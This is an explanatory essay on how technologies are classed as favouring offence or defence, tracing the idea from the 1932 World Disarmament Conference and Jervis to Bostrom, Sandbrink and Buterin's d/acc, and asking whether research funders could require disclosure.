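# Defence-favouring and offence-favouring technologies: how they are told apart, and whether research funders could require disclosure

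## What does it mean for a technology to favour defence or offence?

Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect against attack. A nuclear warhead helps an attacker destroy a town, for example, while a cheap test that finds a virus in the town's sewage helps protect its residents. Scholars of war between states developed terms for this distinction decades ago, and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, brought them to many more readers in a 2023 essay on technology.

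The offence-defence balance in a given setting is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. A technology is defence-favouring if its development and spread shift that balance towards those who protect, and offence-favouring if they shift it towards those who attack. Several words in these definitions need care, starting with "attack".

### What counts as an attack

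In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) uses "attack" broadly, to mean acting against people's interests in a way "that they feel the need to react to". This covers invasion and burglary, but also breaking into a computer, releasing a pathogen, sending a scam email and running a campaign of lies. It excludes the many small conflicts of interest that people ignore. The definition may still be too broad. A baker who undercuts the shop next door acts against a neighbour's interests and provokes a reaction, but few people would call that an attack.

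The definition also does not settle who counts as the attacker. Buterin uses "cyber defence" for cases where reasonable people can agree on the attacker, such as theft from a digital wallet, and "info defence" for cases where they often cannot, such as a dispute over what counts as misinformation.

Defence is whatever makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful when it does. This includes walls, but also the ability to recover. Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated defence in the physical world, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast or radiation. Being able to feed itself helps a town withstand a missile attack, even though it doesn't stop the missiles. Many defences also work when there is no attacker. An air filter removes a natural virus as readily as one that somebody released.

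The attacker is not necessarily in the wrong. A police raid on a smuggler's warehouse goes against the smuggler's interests, so the steel door that delays the officers is a defence. Buterin argues separately that a world where defence is easy is on the whole safer and freer, but a technology can favour defence while protecting the wrong people.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a technology "offensive" may mean any of these:

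- It can serve an attack.
- Its makers built it to attack.
- It helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
- The whole field, or the whole world, favours attackers.

Only the claim about who gets more help classifies the technology.

Almost anything can be used in an attack. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that the invention of the airplane already implied the possibility of bombing.

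The makers' purpose is more informative, but makers are poor judges of their technology's effects. Sandberg recounts that when Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Purpose can also mislead in the other direction. Companies run attack software against their own networks to find the holes before a criminal does, so a program written purely for breaking in may on balance help defenders, if they run it early and repair what it finds.

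A claim that a whole field favours offence or defence describes who has the advantage there, and the causes may have nothing to do with any new tool. Buterin argues that Switzerland owes its survival as a decentralised democracy in large part to its mountains. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites a rule of thumb that an invader on land needs three times the defender's force, and a common belief, well short of a consensus, that attackers have the advantage in computer security. A new protection for computers favours defence even if attackers remain ahead, because it narrows their lead. For this reason, Lohn thinks it matters less to settle who is ahead than to find out whether a development such as AI moves the balance, and which way.

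Whether a technology favours defence or offence depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose burglars in a city succeed in one attempt out of ten. A new lock-opening tool goes on sale and the rate rises to three in ten, so the tool looks offence-favouring. But lock makers also buy the tool, use it to find their weak designs and replace them, and some years later burglars succeed only one time in twenty. Over the longer period, the tool seems to have favoured defence. That conclusion holds only if the lock makers would not have found the weaknesses anyway. If they would have, the tool's only lasting contribution was several years of extra burglaries. This is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same city without the tool.

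Researchers who test AI systems make the same kind of comparison for individual users. They measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with working without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released AI models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Classifying a technology as favouring offence or defence also requires measuring uplift to the people who make vaccines and watch for outbreaks, which tests of uplift to would-be attackers do not do.

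"Balance" also has more than one meaning. Lohn writes that it can refer to the strength of the incentive to attack, what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far one party can coerce another, or how much inconvenience defence imposes, such as the frustration of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition could or should cover them all. For example, an offline copy of a hospital's records reduces the damage from a break-in but doesn't make break-ins harder. A claim that a technology favours defence is therefore incomplete unless it names the setting and the outcome. Formal measures also have to start by specifying both.

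### Why dual-use is a different property

A dual-use technology can be used both for beneficial or protective ends and for harm. Calling a technology dual-use leaves open which use it helps more.

A door lock is dual-use, since a kidnapper can use one to hold a victim. It still favours defence, because households that want to keep strangers out vastly outnumber kidnappers and get far more from it. It does not have to be perfect to be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that imperfect bans on dangerous technology can be worthwhile, and compares them to the locks on his own house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still well worth having.

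A lock pick is dual-use because a burglar can break into a house with it and a locksmith can let in an owner who has lost the key. It probably favours offence, but only slightly, because burglars can already force doors or break windows. The locksmith's use is beneficial, but it doesn't protect anyone from attack. The term "dual-use" covers benefits of any kind, whereas the offence-defence balance counts only protection. A technology can therefore favour attackers and still be worth having for other reasons.

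A pathogen detector helps defenders much more than attackers. An attacker might use one to check a pathogen before releasing it, but a health service can use one to learn of an outbreak while few people are ill. Buterin includes cheap rapid tests and wastewater monitoring among the defences he wants more of.

Nuclear technology shows how being dual-use differs from favouring offence or defence. Nuclear power is dual-use because a civilian programme can bring a country closer to a bomb. The bomb is dual-use too. Sandberg recalls Project Plowshare, an American scheme to use nuclear explosives for massive civil engineering. Yet Buterin calls nuclear weapons offence-favouring and nuclear power neutral. We can distinguish the two by asking whether attackers or defenders gain more from each. The answer is disputed and depends on the criteria one applies, since some people regard a nuclear force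 that exists only to retaliate as defensive.

### Neutral technologies, and labels that move

A technology is neutral when it leaves the balance between offence and defence roughly unchanged. It may barely affect either side, which is how Buterin sees nuclear power, or it may help both by similar amounts, as faster computers might. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective". But if both sides grow stronger together, attacks may do far more damage when they succeed, even if they succeed no more often than before. Nielsen thinks that even neutral developments move power within a society towards technocrats.

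Bostrom made an exception for neutral advances by countries "we identify as responsible", which he counted as gains because they widen those countries' lead over potential enemies. With that exception, a technology can't be classified without knowing who holds it. Buterin is wary of this reasoning when applied to weapons, because it seems to require believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

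Who holds a technology also matters in less political ways. The attackers Lohn describes range from states to thrill seekers using publicly available hacking tools, and the defenders range from large banks with round-the-clock security teams to small organisations that can't afford them. A program that finds software flaws may help a bank that repairs them the same day but hurt a small firm that leaves them unrepaired. Nielsen points out that even a vaccine becomes in effect a weapon when one group denies it to another. Developers of open-weight AI models give up the choice of who holds them, because they publish the trained parameters and anyone can then run and modify the models.

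Whether a technology favours defence or offence can also change over time, because a defence protects nobody until people install it. The adoption lag, the time between a defence becoming available and its being in use where attacks occur, can be long even when the stakes are very high. For example, permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorised use, began to appear on American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Sandberg writes that they were mandatory, but the military resented them, installation lagged for many years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

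Publishing knowledge can do harm from the first day, because defenders need time to act on it. A researcher who publishes a flaw in widely used software informs attackers and defenders at the same time, but the defenders still have to write a repair, test it and persuade everyone to install it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads to people who could use it to do harm. Publishing the flaw may favour offence for a month and defence for the following ten years. Buterin concedes that technologies may play different roles at different time horizons.

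Whether a technology favours offence or defence also depends on the defences already in place. Sandberg expects that a fully developed quantum computer will be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use. It would heavily favour attackers if it arrived tomorrow, but would be of little use to codebreakers if everyone had already moved to encryption it cannot break.

So the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as what they are. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, the policy of advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones by speeding up the first, delaying the second, or both. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes it as a consideration for governing innovation. Besides defensive technologies, Sandberg counts two other kinds as risk-reducing. Safety technologies modify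 the dangerous thing itself, as the coded locks did, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. Buterin has a closely related programme, d/acc, which is his name for accelerating technology that is defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes the aim as tools that are naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying.

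### Why a funder might care

Research funders have to choose what to support before any of these effects are visible. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to stop its publication. American engineers translated his book and drew on it to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg remarks that if Cold War censors could miss the military value of this work, a panel reading grant applications can hardly expect to judge correctly every time.

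This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, where acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. Funders cannot avoid the problem by declining to judge. Buterin wrote that a fully neutral version of one funding mechanism, which matches donations from the public without any way to vote against a project, "would fund both sides of a war". But Nielsen notes that funders increasingly pay for work because it counts as differential technology development, and he worries that loose definitions could lead them to create more problems than they solve.

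*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes that it is sometimes possible to anticipate a technology's impact and sometimes possible to influence its timing, and it lists government and philanthropic research funding among the places where this idea could apply. Funders could apply it modestly through a disclosure requirement, a condition that applicants or grantees report specified facts or judgements about their research. Applicants usually know the work better than the funder does, and before awarding the money the funder can still ask for changes, attach conditions or decline.

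## Where did the distinction come from before 2023?

The distinction grew out of two largely separate bodies of work, both of which Buterin drew on. Diplomats and scholars of war asked whether states would fight less if they avoided certain weapons. Decades later, researchers worried about technological catastrophe asked which inventions should be developed first.

### The conference that tried to ban offensive weapons

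In February 1932 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, brought delegates from some sixty states to Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference. They began with a draft treaty that a commission had spent six years preparing, with blanks for the size of each country's forces. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004) recounts that discussion of how to carry out the reductions soon stagnated.

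On 22 April the conference approved a different principle, "qualitative disarmament", under which states would give up whole classes of weapon or place them under international control, rather than cut everyone's forces by some amount. A country that gave up only what it needed to invade its neighbours would keep everything it needed to defend itself. Germany had a further reason to like the idea, because the Treaty of Versailles already barred it from having tanks and military aircraft. That month Chancellor Heinrich Brüning offered to keep to the limits on "offensive" weapons if all other countries did the same.

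The conference asked expert commissions on land, sea and air forces to select the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", "most efficacious against national defence" or "most threatening to civilians". A weapon can meet one of these criteria but not another. A heavy gun that can destroy a frontier fort may never come within range of a town, while a bomber threatens towns whichever side started the war.

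On land, the delegations argued about tanks. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, the British delegation wanted to count every armoured vehicle over 25 tons as specifically offensive. The French delegation refused, arguing that only tanks of about 70 tons should count because only those could be used against permanent fortifications. Both positions had some logic, since a 25-ton tank could overrun a country without concrete forts, and France was building such forts. But each delegation had also drawn the line where it would lose little. Britain wanted to keep its lighter tanks, partly for police work in the colonies.

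Delegations divided in the same way over warships. Britain, the United States and Japan, which had the largest battle fleets, said that battleships were not offensive, and other delegations said that they were. *Disarmament Overtures*, a news report from that May, describes the naval commission's findings as inconclusive, only a record of differing views on battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines.

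A special committee of fourteen states considered chemical and bacteriological weapons and made more progress. According to the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), the members agreed unanimously that gas was among the weapons most threatening to civilians, because nobody can control it after its release. Most also thought it was offensive, but others held that it could serve defenders just as well. The members saw no point in arguing further, since their agreement about civilians was enough to justify including gas in the ban. They condemned germ weapons whether or not these met any of the three tests, and flame-throwers for their cruelty.

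Many of these governments could not agree about tanks, so the question of who a weapon hurts seems to have been easier to settle than which side it helps. But they also gave up little by agreeing. The Soviet delegation complained that the agreement mostly restated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an existing treaty against using gas in war. It wanted a ban on preparing for chemical warfare in peacetime, which would have been much harder to write. The committee itself had observed that chemicals become weapons only when people use them that way, and that much of the equipment also has peaceful uses.

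In June President Herbert Hoover proposed to cut world spending on arms by a third and to abolish bombers, tanks, heavy guns, and chemical and biological weapons. The German, Soviet and Italian delegations agreed. France did not, because the plan offered it no guarantee against attack, but Davies thinks that British hostility did more than France's refusal to defeat the plan. In April John Simon, the British foreign secretary, had proposed singling out offensive weapons, but in July he opposed the complete abolition of either tanks or aerial bombing. Hoover's plan also required rather little of the United States, whose army it left almost untouched.

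The conference probably failed mainly because Germany wanted equal rights, France wanted security first, and nobody found terms that satisfied both. But the British draft treaty of March 1933 suggests that definitions were also a problem, because it relied on numbers, limiting tanks to sixteen tons and mobile guns to a calibre of four inches. Britain had proposed a limit of 25 tons for tanks a year earlier, and tanks had not become more offensive in the meantime. Germany left for good that October, and the conference broke up in June 1934.

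### Jervis and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, returned to the Geneva debates and explained more clearly why the distinction would matter if anyone could draw it. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

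Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

Robert Jervis says that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then separates two possible meanings. The first concerns how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later built a formal measure on a cost ratio of this kind. The second concerns whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

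Spending matters most for arms races. In Jervis's account, a defensive advantage makes each state's reply to its rival's arms smaller than the last. Suppose a state adds 100 units of arms and its rival can restore its own safety with 50. If the first state answers with 25, and each later reply is also half the one before, the race adds 200 units in total and dies out. If each reply has to be larger than the last, the race has no natural end.

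Before 1914, Europe's leaders assumed from Bismarck's quick, easy victories that the next war would also reward the attacker. When war seemed likely, each army therefore wanted to move first and disrupt the other's mobilisation. The navies felt no such pressure, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage on land too. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory.

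Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate in the interwar negotiations, thought states could not tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Simon replied that some cases were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if no fine line separated the two. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, but concedes that no simple definition exists and that in many cases nobody can reach a judgment.

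His own test starts from the idea that defence essentially means keeping others out of one's territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter theirs. Forts come close, as does Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbours', which hindered any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. Weapons with limited mobility are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, even though these seem obviously defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's planes to arrive.

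For weapons that serve both attack and defence, Jervis asks which side would still want them if the other had none. France could have used tanks to stop the German invasion of 1940, but would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany would have needed tanks even if France had had none, because nothing else could break through the French lines. This comparison classes tanks as offensive, whereas the Geneva experts had argued about their weight.

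Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side has reason to strike first. | States still alarm one another, but modest replies restore their safety, so they can often avoid an arms race. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can arm without threatening others and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still pay. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

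Jervis thinks most periods of history resemble the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, because fortifications usually come with armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. His only example of the world in which offence has the advantage and the forces look different is a hypothetical nuclear one.

His account of Europe before 1914 seems inconsistent. He says that it resembled the most dangerous world, where offence wins and forces look alike, but that the first decade of the century would have belonged to the safest world if leaders had understood their own technology. The machine guns were the same in both descriptions, and only people's beliefs differed. Yet he also writes that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, which is hard to reconcile with placing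 any of those years in the safest world.

The best historical example of the theory at work may be a 1922 naval treaty that made attack harder by limiting fleet sizes and bases, without classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Both sides kept their battleships, but the Japanese fleet was then too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases. Jervis counts the arrangement as at least a temporary success.

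### Whether the balance means anything

Critics doubted that anyone could define or measure the balance well enough to test such a theory. Jack Levy (1984), in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, pointed out that writers had used the term for several things, including the ease of taking territory, the properties of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. A period could therefore favour offence in one sense and defence in another. Scholars also disagreed about which side had the advantage in much of the past, and Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

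Some of Jervis's own material supports Levy. He reports that analysts of the 1973 war first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defence. Closer study cast doubt on that, and he ends without giving a firm judgment about the conventional weapons of his day. If specialists can't tell whether attack or defence has the advantage even after watching a war, they will struggle to predict it.

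In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber argued that history doesn't support the theory's prediction that technologies that increase mobility, such as railways and tanks, help attackers, while those that increase firepower help defenders. He also argued that beliefs about the balance did little to drive leaders' decisions to go to war. The prediction is doubtful for railways because they can help either side. British officials in 1903 valued Afghanistan as a buffer because, without railways there, Russia could not use its greater numbers. But a defender can also use railways to rush reserves to a threatened front, and the lines ahead of an invader may no longer work.

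Sean Lynn-Jones had already answered part of this in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). He argued that the theory doesn't need a list of offensive weapons, because the balance concerns how much an attacker has to invest to offset what a defender invests. This can be assessed for two whole armies even if every weapon in them serves both purposes. His argument seems right as a defence of the balance, but it is less useful to a funder considering a single invention, who has to know which way that invention would shift the balance.

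Jervis came close to this problem when he wrote about missile submarines. He reasoned that when neither superpower can protect its cities, each is safe only because it can retaliate. Missiles hidden at sea preserve that ability, and weapons that hunt submarines threaten it. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could therefore give up research on hunting submarines, which looks the most offensive. But a defender also has reasons to do this research. Without it, the state would know less about what its rival might be able to do, and so could not be confident that its own submarines were safe. It might also need the same techniques to protect merchant ships in a long conventional war.

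Scholars of war passed on the idea that technology can shift the balance between offence and defence. They mostly took the technology as given and studied how states behave once it exists.

### From weapons to research

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considered threats to human survival rather than wars between states, and asked what people could do before a dangerous technology arrived. He introduced his answer, in a passage that Nielsen reproduces almost in full, by doubting that bans would be enough. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent someone from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does limited damage, but not for destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal.

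On his account, people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He called his proposal differential technological development, meaning "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gave special weight to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In a 2019 restatement he replaced "implementation" with "development" and added technologies that reduce risks from nature. The change of word matters for funders because they pay for development and often have little say over what happens afterwards.

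Biotechnology was one of his main examples. He wanted to promote research on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological warfare agents and the means of delivering them for as long as possible. He thought neutral advances, which help both sides equally, could still reduce natural hazards or bring benefits unrelated to security.

For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack with it, because he thought it extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many people have it. Nielsen agrees, but says a monopoly can sometimes delay the spread. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for making computer chips, and the United States has used this to restrict sales to China. Rivals may need more than a decade to catch up.

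Some entries on Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting look surprising now. It included surveillance, because it can help enforce rules, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it might help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. He acknowledged that superintelligence was itself dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face those dangers sooner or later. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. Bostrom gave a goal and some examples, but no procedure for deciding which technologies belonged on which list.

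Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg took up the idea in 2022 and tried to make it usable by people who govern research. They observed that responsible innovation efforts had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. They proposed considering a portfolio of technologies together, because one technology can change how risky another is. They modelled this approach on climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of the polluting ones they can replace.

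Research on a dangerous virus can illustrate the three kinds of risk-reducing technology that they wanted to advance early. A vaccine is defensive because it protects people if the virus gets out. A better containment cabinet is a safety technology because it makes the research less likely to cause an outbreak. A harmless stand-in that carries only the virus's outer proteins is a substitute if it lets scientists answer the same question without growing the virus itself. A funder uneasy about an application could pay for any of these first instead of simply approving or refusing the work.

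The approach needs both foresight and influence over timing, and a funder may have one without the other. For example, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption is foreseeable, but no single funder can stop people from building them. A funder can still pay to have replacement encryption ready sooner.

The approach does not always require foresight, however. According to the 2022 version, it may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Fossil fuels were in use worldwide long before governments set out to replace them, but cheaper clean energy still reduces the damage. In such a case, a funder only has to recognise an existing harm, which is much easier than predicting one from a grant application.

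By the December 2023 revision, Sandberg and his co-authors had become more cautious and renamed their responsible innovation "principle" a "consideration". They added that it does not replace broader governance of innovation, and that any options it generates should go through a more holistic assessment. A funder would therefore only need to look at timing and interactions before weighing everything else, whereas a principle might require it to justify every grant for risk-increasing work.

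The authors addressed both versions to regulators and companies as well as public and philanthropic funders, and thought the approach could be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

This second body of work passed on the idea that research funders can influence which technologies are developed first. Its categories are broader than offence and defence. A vaccine helps people under attack, but a containment cabinet mainly prevents accidents, and a solar panel replaces a coal plant without defending anyone from an attacker. A funder that asked applicants only whether their work favours attackers or defenders could overlook the cabinet and the solar panel.

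## What did Buterin argue in 2023, and what has he changed since?

Buterin published "My techno-optimism" on 27 November 2023, during a public quarrel about how fast AI should advance. In October the investor Marc Andreessen had called for new enthusiasm about technology, and for free markets as the way to build it, in a "techno-optimist manifesto". In November the board of OpenAI tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the company was moving too fast.

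Buterin described his feelings about techno-optimism as "warm, but nuanced". He agreed with Andreessen about the benefits of technology, but was less confident that markets alone would choose the right technologies.

### Direction as well as speed

Buterin's evidence for the benefits of technology is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the overall rise is much larger than any of them. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm, and he is uneasy about slowing even one sector because others depend on it.

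But Buterin argues that people have to decide which technologies they want, because the pursuit of profit will not select them automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, liked this argument but noticed that Buterin never specified how markets should change. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen cites Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. If he is right, someone other than ordinary customers has to pay for much defensive technology, and research funders are obvious candidates.

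Buterin's optimism does not extend to AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake people. He fears that it could cause human extinction, and in a 2024 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours he put the chance of a terrible outcome of this kind at about 8 or 9%. He also fears that AI could let a small elite control a country permanently. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that 500 people could one day similarly govern a whole population.

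This second fear made him distrust plans to put one organisation in charge of advanced AI. In nine polls, he asked his social media followers whether they would rather give a single body a ten-year monopoly on the technology or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they could be expected to oppose centralised solutions. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

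### Mountains, islands and steppes

Buterin wanted to reduce risk without concentrating power, and he thought making defence easier could achieve this. When attacks fail, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. He also argues that free government survives more easily where defence is easy.

Buterin takes his examples from geography. One is mountainous Switzerland, where cantons hold much of the power and voters decide major questions by referendum. Another is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose anarchist societies James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Both kept their independence largely because of their mountains. Buterin sees the open Eurasian steppes as the opposite case. He said in his interview that people there had to "conquer or be conquered", which led to harsh government. He also draws on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime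 and continental powers. The sea hinders invading armies but lets merchants come and go easily.

Buterin hopes that technology can make everyone easier to defend, as terrain did for the Swiss. This could plausibly lead to freer government, since a community that can protect itself has less need of a strong ruler, but a handful of chosen cases is thin evidence. Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to hold, and it has not become a liberal democracy. The British Empire, Buterin's own example of a maritime power, was hard to invade at home, but its navy helped it to conquer other people.

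Castles are an even more awkward case, because they made defence much easier but protected lords from their own subjects as well as from rival lords. Buterin acknowledged this in 2025, when he wrote that he wanted defence like Switzerland's, not like medieval feudalism's. With that qualification, the political argument depends on who can afford the defence. A cheap air filter could protect any household, but the government that owns a missile shield decides whom the shield protects.

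Buterin's other political argument, which does not rely on geography, is that governments have less reason to coerce anyone when people can protect themselves. More secure computers would let police catch hackers while invading less privacy, and earlier vaccines would give health officials less reason to pursue people who spread disease. He concedes that this has limits, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

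### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by size, into large things such as tanks and small things such as viruses. He divides the world of bits by whether people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Domain | Typical attacks | Defences he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | Invasion, missiles, nuclear war | Satellite internet, home solar power, local food production |
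| Micro physical, or bio | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Theft from a digital wallet, break-ins | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs, cryptography |
| Information | Scams, misinformation | Shared fact-checking, warnings in wallets, prediction markets |

Weapons are mostly missing from the macro physical row, although they are what most people mean by "defence". In the interview, Buterin noted that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. Even so, he was reluctant to promote military technology, because someone who builds it to help Ukraine cannot know which war it will be used in a few years later. He preferred things that help people survive without long supply chains, and thought these were unlikely to turn out to be useful for attack.

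He is most specific about biology. He imagines a system that detects a new pathogen automatically and gives people around the world a vaccine within a month, ideally as a nose spray that they can make locally and take themselves. Meanwhile, cleaner indoor air would slow the spread.

Among cyber defences, he favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, someone could use a digital passport to prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. A website could then exclude fake accounts without collecting its users' identities.

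Information is harder because somebody has to decide what is false. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) in which users attach corrections to posts and vote on one another's corrections. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a set of highlights from the 2024 interview, includes his account of how it works. The algorithm estimates two numbers for each note, its helpfulness and its political polarity, and two for each voter, friendliness and polarity. In simplified form, it predicts each vote like this:

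vote = note's helpfulness + voter's friendliness + (note's polarity × voter's polarity)

If a note has a polarity of −1, the prediction rises by 1 for a voter with a polarity of −1 and falls by 1 for a voter with a polarity of +1. The algorithm can therefore attribute partisan support to polarity, and it displays notes with high helpfulness, which people across the spectrum tend to like. No official has to decide what is true, but a true correction may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

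Buterin admits that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" some of these tools into defence. Pol.is, for example, helps communities find points of agreement, and there may be no attacker at all. In 2025 he added a "survive vs thrive" axis to his chart of defensive technologies, which makes room for such tools.

### What was new

Buterin wrote that the core idea of d/acc had roots in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and calls the idea differential technology development. He recommended the 2022 paper by Sandbrink and others. He added that, for an effective altruist, d/acc was a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

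Buterin's main contribution was to combine the idea of promoting defensive technologies with decentralisation. Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, which Buterin regards as one of the main dangers. Buterin calls for defences that work without a trusted authority, so a funder who accepts his view would have to ask who controls a defence as well as whether it works.

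Buterin thought AI safety campaigners mostly told developers to stop, while the rival movement known as effective accelerationism, or e/acc, told them they were already heroes. He urged them to keep building, and even make a profit, but to be more selective about what they built. This may explain why the essay appealed to people on both sides. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI doom had ever shared approvingly.

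Buterin expected people to disagree about which technologies count as defensive. He compared this to defining freedom, where people can argue about whether high taxes reduce it or welfare programmes increase it without giving up the concept. Nielsen was less comfortable with this. Many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, and he thought "whose interest is this in?" was often a clearer question, though people who spread misinformation can sincerely believe they are helping. Buterin's reply works for a general philosophy, where doubtful cases can stay unresolved, but it helps a funder much less, because the funder still has to decide on applications that involve them.

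### Paying for good projects and discouraging bad ones

Buterin had already seen how hard it is to act against bad projects. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds work around Ethereum through quadratic funding. This method matches donations in a way that rewards broad support. In the standard formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that receives $1 from each of a hundred people is entitled to $10,000, while one that receives $100 from a single person is entitled to only $100 and gets no match. When the matching fund is too small, the organisers scale the payments down.

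In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers, whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin noticed that donors could signal that a project was a public good but not that it was a public bad. For the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let a person pay $1 to reduce a project's funding and in effect pass that funding to the other projects. He reports that "lots of people hated it".

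He takes this as a small example of how groups without a central authority generally find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward benefit. He thinks this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a board. But one episode in one community is weak evidence for so broad a claim. People may have objected to the particular method, since paying to take money away from a named person looks like a personal attack. A foundation that rejects an application takes nothing from the applicant, so it may provoke less anger.

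Buterin's own philanthropy relies on the kind of judgement a board makes. In 2021 he received a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which funded two organisations. CryptoRelief first responded to the immediate Covid crisis and then began building up medical research in India. Balvi funds ambitious projects to detect, prevent and treat Covid and other airborne diseases. Its grants have supported ultraviolet disinfection, cheap air-quality tests, vaccines, research on Long Covid and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics.

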